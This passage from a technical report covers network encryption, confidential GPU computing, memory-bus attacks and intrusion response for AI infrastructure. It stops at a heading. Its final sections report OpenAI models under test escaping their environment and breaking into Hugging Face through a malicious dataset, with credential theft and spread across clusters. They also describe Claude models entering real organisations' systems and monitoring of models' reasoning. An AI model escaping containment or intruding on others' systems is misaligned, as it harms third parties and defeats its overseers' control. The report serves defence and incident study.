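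With a separate key for each sender, each has its own allowance, and the time goes back to between 5.5 seconds and 17 minutes. Replacing a key every few seconds would be a burden if each change required a message, but Ultra Ethernet can avoid this by including part of the packet counter in the key calculation. For instance, if the calculation uses all but the counter's lowest 27 bits, both ends switch to a new key every 2²⁷ packets without exchanging messages. The 48-bit counter would last one sender about 133 days at this speed.

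The domain key still needs replacing, though much less often. Receivers can hold more than one domain key at a time, so packets already in transit remain readable when the key changes.

### What operators actually run

TSS is optional, and there is little evidence that anyone uses it in production. The reference page *Ultra Ethernet* lists AMD's Pensando Pollara 400, a network card that AMD calls "Ultra Ethernet ready" and which supports many of the standard's features. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* describes Rambus circuit designs that run TSS at up to 1.6 terabits per second, but these are components for network card makers. In *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), the chip company Broadcom lists MACsec, PSP and TSS as options for networks within and between data centres, but doesn't say which ones its customers have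 enabled.

The specification that manufacturers work from is also still changing. In January 2026, Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) corrected the example code for constructing the 256-bit domain key, because the code didn't match the reference software. In July, Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) clarified how to create the secret mask in one of the key modes. Two cards that differ on either point couldn't decrypt each other's packets. Such corrections are normal for a new standard of more than 500 pages, and Hoefler and colleagues predicted them.

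An Ultra Ethernet cluster with TSS turned off has much the same weakness as RoCE. Each packet carries a job number, and the receiver uses it to decide whether the sender may write to its memory. Without TSS, someone who can alter or forge packets on the network can presumably copy a valid job number, just as they can copy a memory key in RoCE.

Operators encrypt ordinary data-centre traffic more widely. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google and Meta both use TLS inside their data centres. TLS normally runs over TCP, so it can protect the frontend network's traffic but not RDMA between accelerators. Google has the best-documented protection for that RDMA traffic, with the 1RMA card and PSP.

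In August 2026, Meta announced MetaRoCE, an RDMA protocol for clusters of up to a million accelerators. MetaRoCE spreads each connection's packets over many paths and is designed to tolerate some packet loss. Every packet carries its own destination memory address, so the receiving card can store packets in whatever order they arrive. In a test on 64 machines with AMD accelerators, MetaRoCE kept about 86% of its throughput when the network lost 1% of packets, a loss rate that would severely slow ordinary RoCE.

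Meta's announcement of MetaRoCE is about performance and doesn't mention encryption or authentication. The full specification, which Meta scheduled for October, may cover them. If it doesn't, operators will have to add protection at a lower network layer, for example with MACsec on each link. Meta advertises that MetaRoCE also works in rented clouds. Users there don't control the network, so they have the most need for end-to-end encryption.

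### Training across several sites

A developer that needs more power than one site can supply has to train across several sites. *SDR-RDMA* (Khalilov, Shen and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI staff saying they needed several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough computing power. Meta plans for jobs that span buildings thousands of kilometres apart.

Which data leaves a data centre depends on how the sites divide the work, though raw training data can often stay where it is. Inam and colleagues describe two common arrangements, in which machines either exchange gradients directly with each other or send them to a central server and receive updated weights in return. An eavesdropper on the link to the central server can copy the model. An 800 Gb/s link would carry Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights in about eight seconds. Gradients are less directly useful, but they can reveal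 something about the training data, and someone who already has an early copy of the weights could use them to track later changes.

By 2022 Google had been encrypting traffic between its data centres for almost a decade, and had gradually extended this to nearly all its data in transit. Gao and colleagues note that an interception incident in 2013 sped up the industry's adoption of encryption. Links between data centres are also easier to encrypt than a cluster's internal network, because there are far fewer of them and each needs only a device at each end.

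The choice of protocol depends on who owns the equipment between the sites. If the operator has its own fibre, MACsec can protect the whole link, since no intermediate switch has to decrypt the traffic. If the traffic passes through another company's routers, the operator needs IPsec or another protocol that works from site to site. Google uses PSP for its own traffic and IPsec between sites where it has to work with other companies' equipment.

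Long distances complicate key changes and replay protection. A link of 3,750 kilometres has a round trip of about 25 milliseconds in Khalilov's calculations. At 800 Gb/s, about 1.25 gigabytes are in transit in each direction, or roughly 300,000 packets of 4,096 bytes. When the sender changes keys, the receiver has to keep the old key until all the packets encrypted with it have arrived. To prevent replays, IPsec receivers reject packets whose sequence numbers are too far behind the newest one. If two routes differ in delay by only one millisecond, a packet on the slower route can arrive about 24,000 places late. If the receiver's limit is lower, it will discard legitimate packets.

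Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from deleting packets, and on a long link even a few deletions can slow a transfer considerably. In a model of a 3,750-kilometre link at 400 Gb/s, Khalilov and colleagues found that losing more than one packet in 10,000 made a 128-megabyte transfer take three to ten times as long, because each retransmission adds another long round trip. Such an attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary packet loss, which varied up to a thousandfold between trials on a real link of about 350 kilometres between two Swiss data centres. Sending spare data along with the original lets the receiver reconstruct what is missing, which reduces the harm from both accidental loss and attacks.

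#### Keeping customers apart

Several customers may use the same links between data centres. Cloud companies commonly separate their traffic with VXLAN, which wraps each customer's packets in another packet labelled with a network number. Switches use a companion protocol, EVPN, to find out which machines belong to which network. VXLAN allows about 16 million separate networks, compared with 4,096 under the older VLAN system. Inam and colleagues emulated two data centres to study this arrangement for AI training.

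VXLAN doesn't encrypt traffic. It keeps customers apart as long as every switch handles the labels correctly, but someone who taps the cable can read the traffic on every network it carries, and a configuration mistake can connect two customers' networks. An operator can encrypt the whole link to stop outsiders from reading the traffic. To protect customers from each other as well, the operator needs separate keys for each one, for instance through its own IPsec channel or its own secure domain in Ultra Ethernet.

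### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An attacker who can't decrypt traffic today may store it and try to decrypt it later. Storing everything would be expensive, since a full 800 Gb/s link carries over 8,600 terabytes a day. But an attacker who knew when to record could fit the weights from the example above on a few ordinary disks. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so the long-term risk may be greater for users' conversations and confidential training data.

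The weak point is how the two ends agree on a key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most systems have used to do this over an open network, though it would give only limited help against AES with 256-bit keys. An attacker who had recorded the key exchange could then recover the AES key and decrypt everything sent under it.

Systems differ in how much this affects them:

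- MACsec with a long-term key that administrators installed by hand involves no public-key exchange, so it has little to fear from quantum computers. But anyone who later steals the long-term key can unlock the recorded traffic keys too.
- IPsec normally agrees on keys through a public-key exchange and needs a new method. It can also mix in a secret that both sites already share.
- PSP depends on whatever delivers its keys. If that is TLS, then TLS needs the upgrade.
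- In Ultra Ethernet, the sensitive moment is the delivery of the domain key. An attacker who recorded and later broke that one delivery could read the traffic of the entire domain.

ML-KEM, the US standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, relies on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many systems combine it with an older key exchange method, so that an attacker has to break both.

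In March 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, in case someone finds a much faster way to solve the lattice problems ML-KEM relies on. HQC relies on error-correcting codes instead.

There is little reason to wait for more certainty about lattices, because quantum computers threaten the older methods anyway. Combining ML-KEM with an older method protects against a flaw in ML-KEM that ordinary computers can exploit. It wouldn't help if someone found a quantum algorithm that broke ML-KEM, since a computer able to run that algorithm could presumably break the older method too. For the few links between its data centres, an operator can add a secret installed in advance at both ends, which doesn't depend on lattices. Installing such secrets for every pair of servers in a large cluster would be much harder.

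### What encryption leaves exposed

Network encryption ends at the network card or the server, where the data is decrypted. An intruder who can run code there can read the data without breaking the encryption, and researchers have found internal services without authentication in inference servers that give such intruders a way in. Hoefler and colleagues say that TSS doesn't cover the path between the card and the host's memory, which needs its own protection.

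Shared keys can also spread the effects of a break-in. Every member of a secure domain has the domain key, and anyone with that key can calculate every sender's key. An attacker who extracts it from a single member can read the whole domain's traffic and pose as other members. Separate sender keys solve the problem of short key lifetimes but don't prevent this. Operators can reduce the risk by creating a small domain for each job and by using cards that never reveal the key to the server's software. PSP's separate keys for each connection limit the damage more, but require many more key exchanges.

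Encryption leaves addresses visible because switches need them to deliver packets, and anyone on the path can still measure the packets' size and timing. Training produces regular bursts of traffic as machines exchange gradients, so an observer could probably estimate how many machines are working on a job, how long each step takes and when the job stops. Dummy traffic would hide this pattern, but it would use up expensive bandwidth that operators buy for training.

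Finally, someone has to create, deliver, replace and withdraw the keys. A management service that hands out domain keys is an attractive target because it can admit a new member to any domain. An administrator may also forget to install the next MACsec key before the old one expires. The link may then stop working, and a large training job may stop with it. Under that pressure, staff may be tempted to turn the encryption off.

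## Can a model be protected from the machine it runs on?

A server's owner can normally read everything in its memory, including model weights. Confidential computing can block software attacks by the owner, but an owner who opens the case can also try physical attacks on the hardware.

### Firmware and the management controller

When a server powers on, its firmware runs first. It sets up the memory and devices, then loads the operating system, so malicious firmware can alter the operating system before any security program starts.

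The management controller has a similarly wide reach. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a technician who logs in to it gets the equivalent of a screen and keyboard attached to the server, and can also install new firmware on the GPUs. An intruder who logs in gets the same access.

CVE-2024-54085 was a flaw of this kind in MegaRAC, controller software from AMI that many server makers build into their products. It let an attacker bypass the login over the network and received a severity score of 10 out of 10. In June 2025, the US agency CISA listed it as a flaw that attackers were using.

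Servers have two defences against altered firmware. In secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the maker's signature on the next piece and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. In measured boot, the device hashes each piece before running it and keeps the hashes where later software can't change them. An outside verifier can then compare them with the maker's published values. This can reveal an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw, which a signature check alone might accept, but measured boot doesn't stop altered firmware from running.

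*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 creates the key that signs its attestation reports. The GPU starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture, then derives the key by combining a secret burned into the chip with hashes of its firmware. If the firmware is altered, the GPU derives a different key and can't sign with the original one.

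The comparison is useful only if somebody makes it before handing over anything valuable, and confidential computing builds this step into the process. It also restricts the management controller. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block the controller from every path to customers' data and let it read only general information about the card's health.

### How the key to the weights reaches a rented GPU

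Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a GPU in another company's data centre. It encrypts the weights, uploads them, and keeps the key on its own server.

1. The data centre starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a temporary key that the host's software never sees. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of its memory and from most of its controls. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. Both sides derive session keys from it, 44 of them on the H100 by Gu and colleagues' list.
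3. A program in the virtual machine checks the GPU. It follows a chain of certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes in the GPU's signed report with NVIDIA's reference values. The driver accepts no work until the GPU has been marked as ready.
4. The processor signs a report of its own, with hashes of the software that the virtual machine started. The virtual machine sends both reports to the developer.
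5. The developer verifies the reports, either directly or through a service such as NVIDIA's. If they are in order, it sends the key over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a staging area in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them internally.
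7. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU erases its memory and the session keys.

The developer no longer has to trust the data centre's administrators with the weights, but it still has to trust several others.

| Part of the process | Who has to be trusted | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's isolation | Intel or AMD | Design it correctly and keep the signing keys secret |
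| Software inside the virtual machine | Its authors, including those of the inference server | Leave no flaw that lets an intruder in |
| GPU | NVIDIA | Supply sound hardware, firmware and drivers |
| Checks before the key's release | Intel or AMD, NVIDIA and any outside verifier | Publish correct reference values and revoke bad certificates |
| Building | The data centre's owner | Not tamper with the hardware |

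Confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the inference server. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can read the weights from inside the virtual machine, while the attestation reports still look correct.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay users' requests. But if an intruder takes over a virtual machine later, that machine already has the key. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, which can detect a change in the measured firmware but probably not an intruder who doesn't change it.

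### Hopper and Blackwell compared

NVIDIA introduced full confidential computing with its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and extended it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300).

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's own memory | Unencrypted, but the host can't access it | Apparently the same on the B200 and B300 |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted by the hardware |
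| Link to the processor | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | The same, with a faster direct method planned |
| GPUs in one virtual machine | One or eight | Up to eight |

Researchers disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the H100 does not. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Neither team tested the encryption.

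NVIDIA's own documents don't support the claim. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes encryption of everything that enters or leaves the GPU, and of the links between Blackwell GPUs, but never mentions encrypting HBM. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) mention memory encryption for one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is external to the GPU, but not for the B200. Verma and Drean (2026) state explicitly in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that HBM stays unencrypted. The B200 and B300 therefore most likely protect their memory only by blocking access to it.

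High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the same package as the GPU chip, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it. Gu and colleagues expect that to be difficult, with a high risk of destroying the chip.

Blackwell more clearly improves the links between GPUs. When a model is spread over eight Hopper GPUs, intermediate results travel between them unencrypted, and someone with the right equipment inside the server could read or change them. Blackwell's links have encryption hardware. NVIDIA took a while to deliver this feature, and its release notes from August 2025 still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. A customer later confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that it works on eight.

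Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so Llama 3.1 fits on one protected server. It wouldn't fit on eight H100s unless the developer stored the weights at lower precision.

Protecting a job that spans many servers is much harder. In confidential mode, network cards can't use RDMA to reach GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of 3 gigabytes per second for this route, versus 40 without protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs in the newer Rubin generation. That would be enough to serve very large models, but training runs use thousands of GPUs.

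### What the protection costs

The measured losses range from almost nothing to more than a third of a machine's output. In this table, input and output lengths are in tokens.

| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor with TDX, no GPU | Llama 2 7B, answering requests | About 5–10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
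| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang, input 1,024, output 256 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), input 1,024, output 2,048 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, output 256 | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion weights | About 12% |
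| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5 397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s | Fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.3 70B | 18–32% |

The GPU calculates at its normal speed, because its data is unencrypted internally. Most of the cost comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and they used this to explain the slowdown of a real server. With vLLM answering eight requests at once on a small Qwen model, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces one token per request, so the time per step rose from

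8 / 1,772 ≈ 4.5 milliseconds to 8 / 1,179 ≈ 6.8 milliseconds.

The 2.3-millisecond difference equals about 190 delays of 12 microseconds, close to the roughly 185 instructions vLLM was sending per step. Developers can reduce this slowdown by recording a series of instructions as one bundle, called a CUDA graph, which the processor starts with a single command. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

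SGLang's large loss had another cause. After every step, the server copies the new tokens back to the processor. Normally it can prepare the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the scheduler, so the GPU sits idle. In the modified SGLang, a separate worker waits for the copy instead. Models can run confidentially without code changes, as NVIDIA advertises, but they may then run much more slowly.

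With several GPUs, some of the slowdown remains. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to encrypting the links between the GPUs. They roughly halved it by serving MiniMax on four GPUs instead of eight, which kept 94% of the throughput. But encryption may not explain all of it. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt those links. Most of that delay therefore seems to come from setting up each exchange.

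The two teams' training results also differ widely, and the teams used different software and different kinds of training. Verma and Drean's worst results, losses of 30% and 32%, came from LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less calculation per step than fine-tuning all the weights but needs much of the same communication. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the losses were 18% and 21%. Anyone planning a confidential training job should probably measure the loss first.

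NVIDIA's headline promises 98% of normal performance. In its own table, only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less.

Small workloads can be cheaper to run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues estimated that generating text with Llama 2 7B cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a protected Intel processor. The processor's cost advantage disappeared when the server handled 128 requests at once or when the inputs were long.

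### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues took the position of a hostile administrator who controls the host of a confidential H100. They examined six routes by which data and commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found several leaks:

- NVIDIA's driver encrypts the content of its management commands but not their headers. The host can follow the activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
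- Large memory transfers take longer than small ones, so timing can reveal their size.
- Commands to erase GPU memory carry a signature but no encryption, and the signal that confirms the erasure has neither. A host could tamper with that signal.
- Out of about four million addresses for the GPU's controls, 1,042 still returned data to the host in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do.

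None of this gave the researchers any weights or prompts. But they couldn't inspect the closed-source part of NVIDIA's software that handles the weights and starts the calculations, so they could only infer what protection that route should have. They tested one GPU at a time and didn't examine Blackwell. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Confidential computing also makes no promise about availability. The host can always disconnect the virtual machine or turn off the power.

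### Tapping the memory bus

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the processor's side of the system. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory modules and records the traffic. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000, mostly because they used second-hand parts. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a data centre's owner has.

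The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one location. An observer sees only two encrypted values, but after learning which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract a key used to authenticate the attestation reports of an Intel server. Intel's checks rated that server as fully trusted and up to date.

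With this signing key, the researchers could sign a false report for any software on any computer. A developer who received the valid-looking report would then send the key to the model's weights to a machine with no protection. The researchers also passed the GPU check without breaking into the GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own while running GPU workloads unprotected.

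AMD's processors were vulnerable too. The latest ones can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from someone tapping the bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. These results weaken an argument by Chrapek and colleagues, who considered processors more secure than the H100 partly because processors encrypt their memory.

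AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) also says that such attacks are out of scope and that the research doesn't change its position. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

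NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Its white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", but one of its listed goals is protection against interposers on DDR memory, the type of memory TEE.fail tapped. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and they exclude the attack. A customer who read only the white paper could reasonably expect to be protected from it.

### Does that answer help a customer who distrusts the owner?

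The manufacturers' answer is adequate for many customers. An attacker who steals an administrator's password, breaks in through the management controller or escapes from a neighbouring virtual machine usually has no physical access to the hardware, and confidential computing makes it much harder for them to copy a model. The weaker encryption also made it practical to protect more memory. An older Intel design had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes. Intel's change raised the limit to a terabyte, and Llama 3.1's weights alone take up about 1,600 times the old limit.

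But if the customer's main worry is the data centre's owner, the answer excludes the person the customer wants protection from. The owner controls the building and the host's software and has as much time as an attack requires. The equipment costs very little compared with training and fine-tuning a model, which Chrapek and colleagues estimate can cost tens of millions of dollars. Contracts, the risk of losing customers or the chance that an employee talks may still deter the owner. But relying on these deterrents means trusting the owner, which the customer bought the technology to avoid.

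Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some operators are adopting. One is to verify that a server is in a secure data centre, and the other is to accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. Both make it harder to use a stolen key to pass off another computer as a protected server. Both still depend on someone vouching for the building, so neither helps if the attacker owns an approved site.

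A developer in that position also needs physical control. It could put its own servers in a locked area that the owner's staff can't enter alone, or keep its most valuable weights in its own buildings and rent confidential GPUs only for models whose loss it could tolerate.

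## How are intrusions noticed and contained?

Encryption, patches and hardware isolation are meant to keep intruders out, but any of them can fail, and operators seldom know in advance which one will. They therefore also plan for an intruder who already controls one of their machines. They try to limit what that machine can reach, and to find and remove the intruder before the damage spreads.

### Limiting what one machine can reach

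Network segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks traffic between them unless a rule permits it. For example, a program that processes the datasets users upload to a website needs to collect jobs from a queue, read the files and store its results. If the firewall allows only those three connections, an intruder who takes over the program can't contact the management zone or the servers that hold the model weights. Segmentation is weaker when many segments share a service, such as an internal store of software packages, because an intruder who takes over that service may be able to reach every segment that uses it.

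Outgoing traffic needs rules too, because an intruder usually has to receive instructions from outside and send out whatever they steal. An operator can block every outgoing connection except those to a short list of approved destinations, and can limit the speed of the connections it allows. Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 11 minutes to send out at 10 Gb/s but 18 hours at 100 Mb/s, which gives staff more time to notice. A speed limit doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which can be sent quickly even over a slow connection. An intruder can also send stolen data to an approved destination if anyone can post files there.

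Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to prove their identity. Operators try to give each program its own credential, with few rights and a short life. If a worker program's token gives access to only one upload and expires after an hour, a thief gains little from it. A permanent administrator key copied from the same worker would give the thief access to everything until somebody replaced it. Short lifetimes help less while the intruder is still on the machine, because the intruder can request new tokens just as the worker does. Someone who has copied the key used to sign tokens can also issue their own.

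### Logs, alerts and the people who answer them

To detect intruders, operators log which programs start on each machine, which accounts use the controls for the cluster and the cloud provider, and where outgoing connections go. They send these logs to a separate system so that an intruder who controls a machine can't erase them.

Elastic, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends alerts for four kinds of event:

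- A data-processing worker or web service starts a command shell or a download tool.
- A program collects credentials from settings or files.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for instance from a new address or to read many secrets in a row.
- A recently created program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unfamiliar destination.

These alerts don't depend on knowing which flaw the intruder exploited, so they can work against a zero-day. Elastic advises keeping them on even for approved AI agents. An intruder who takes over an exempted agent won't trigger these alerts, though operators may want to exempt agents because they routinely start programs. The events also appear in different logs. A machine's own log may show someone copying a credential, while only the cluster's or cloud company's log shows the credential being used from somewhere else.

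A single failed login is weak evidence of an intrusion, and staff would soon ignore a system that alerted them to every one. Monitoring software therefore tries to connect weak signals that share a machine, an account or a period of time.

Decoys avoid much of this problem. An operator can leave a fake credential where an intruder would look for one. No employee or program has a reason to use it, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intrusion. SANS, a security training organisation, published a commentary on the Hugging Face case by a co-author of an industry post-mortem. The commentary recommends using decoys liberally because AI agents can't easily tell them from real systems.

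An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. A response plan sets out who is on call, who may disconnect a cluster, and how to rebuild machines from clean copies. The SANS commentary also recommends deciding in advance who may shut down an AI agent. Training runs need the same decision, because an engineer called at night may hesitate to stop thousands of accelerators on their own authority. Rehearsals help find practical mistakes, such as keeping the only copy of the emergency passwords on the cluster that the plan tells staff to disconnect.

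### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to use most of these practices at once. The intruders were OpenAI models under test that had left their restricted environment. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its first account.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset made a processing worker run code. This flaw is closely related to the unsafe file loading found in training tools. The intruder gained control of the underlying machine from the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later found that this had affected 41 workers. The intruder went from running code in one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

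A worker that opens files from untrusted sources will probably run hostile code eventually. The intrusion became serious because the worker could reach credentials that opened other systems. Stricter segmentation and narrower credentials would have addressed that, whatever flaw let the code run.

The intruder worked at a pace no human team could match. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

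| Day in July | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

The Saturday figure works out to one action every 11 seconds on average. The earlier figures include preparation outside Hugging Face's systems, since OpenAI dates the break-in to 11 July. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part directly in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

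#### How the company noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security logs, and that system connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The intrusion might have been flagged sooner. According to Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, which summarises a briefing the team gave to several hundred security leaders, the company's monitoring had raised alerts but assigned them the wrong severity. Conventional tools are designed for an intruder who follows one or two routes, and these agents tried many at once. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful one.

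The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says only that staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If they detected it on Monday, the intruder had been inside for about two days by then. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Some victims do not notice an intrusion. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The Record reports that none of the organisations had detected the intrusion.

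#### Reconstructing 17,000 events

Responders need to know what an intruder touched before they can say what is safe. Hugging Face gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events and had them build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from distractions. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs of the intrusion with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, which seems sensible, although a small company may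 not have the hardware to run a large one.

The agents left behind invented details and pieces of test code, which made the investigation harder. Evron warns that such traces can waste a great deal of defenders' time. Hugging Face was lucky to recover logs, while stopping the intrusion, from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Much of the detailed timeline comes from those logs, and an intruder who deleted them would leave a much less complete record. The count of 17,600 actions includes only those the company could recover.

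#### Removing the intruder and checking what was left

Hugging Face closed the paths that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. According to the SANS commentary, the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it couldn't tell leftover test code from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding takes more work than deleting suspicious files, but it doesn't require finding them all.

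One of Evron's lessons is that an organisation must be able to replace all its credentials at once. If staff replace them one by one, an intruder may use an old credential to obtain its replacement.

The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also checked container images and published packages and found them clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests the models were taking. The intruder also read some technical records of users' searches. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and edited one, but the change never reached production.

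The finding about public files matters most because the site supplies models to much of the industry, and a swapped model would have reached everyone who downloaded it. However, "no evidence of tampering" is only as reliable as the logs and clean copies used to check for it. Users who had recorded the hashes of their models beforehand could check for themselves.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the intrusion

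OpenAI's report shows the same events from the other side, where staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a scan of the research network. Responders trace it to a security test and advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 5–6 July | After an internal package service fails, responders find that someone has gained administrator access to it. They take it offline, rebuild it and restrict its use. |
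| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual use of internal accounts. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with Hugging Face, tells the company and begins containment. |

The tool detected the scan in June, and the responders correctly identified where it came from. They seem to have been reassured by this explanation, even though it meant that a model under test was doing something nobody had intended. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' activity in early July.

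Many research workloads had used the same credential for the package service. Sharing one credential saves staff from creating and distributing thousands, but they can't easily tell from the service's records which workload made a request. If the credential leaks, they have to cut off every workload that uses it to stop one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. The repairs addressed the weaknesses responders had just found, and the tests restarted within two days, before the company understood the whole problem.

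The break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days by 19 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same incident partly because the files OpenAI had preserved contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. The connection would have been harder to make if OpenAI had wiped everything immediately.

OpenAI's planned repairs follow the practices above fairly closely, but with more redundancy. It plans to run riskier workloads in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, with no direct or indirect access to the open internet. The company is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys, and regular automated attempts to break its own restrictions. Several independent controls make sense against an intruder that can find new flaws, but two controls that depend on the same account or management server can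 fail together.

Under the plan, OpenAI's monitors should also notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If on-call staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. That rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI is also working on tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

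Part of this monitoring involves reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but this is a favourable test because the company built the system knowing what had happened. A victim such as Hugging Face cannot use this method because it can see an intruder's actions but not the intruder's reasoning.

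### Two cases from October 2026

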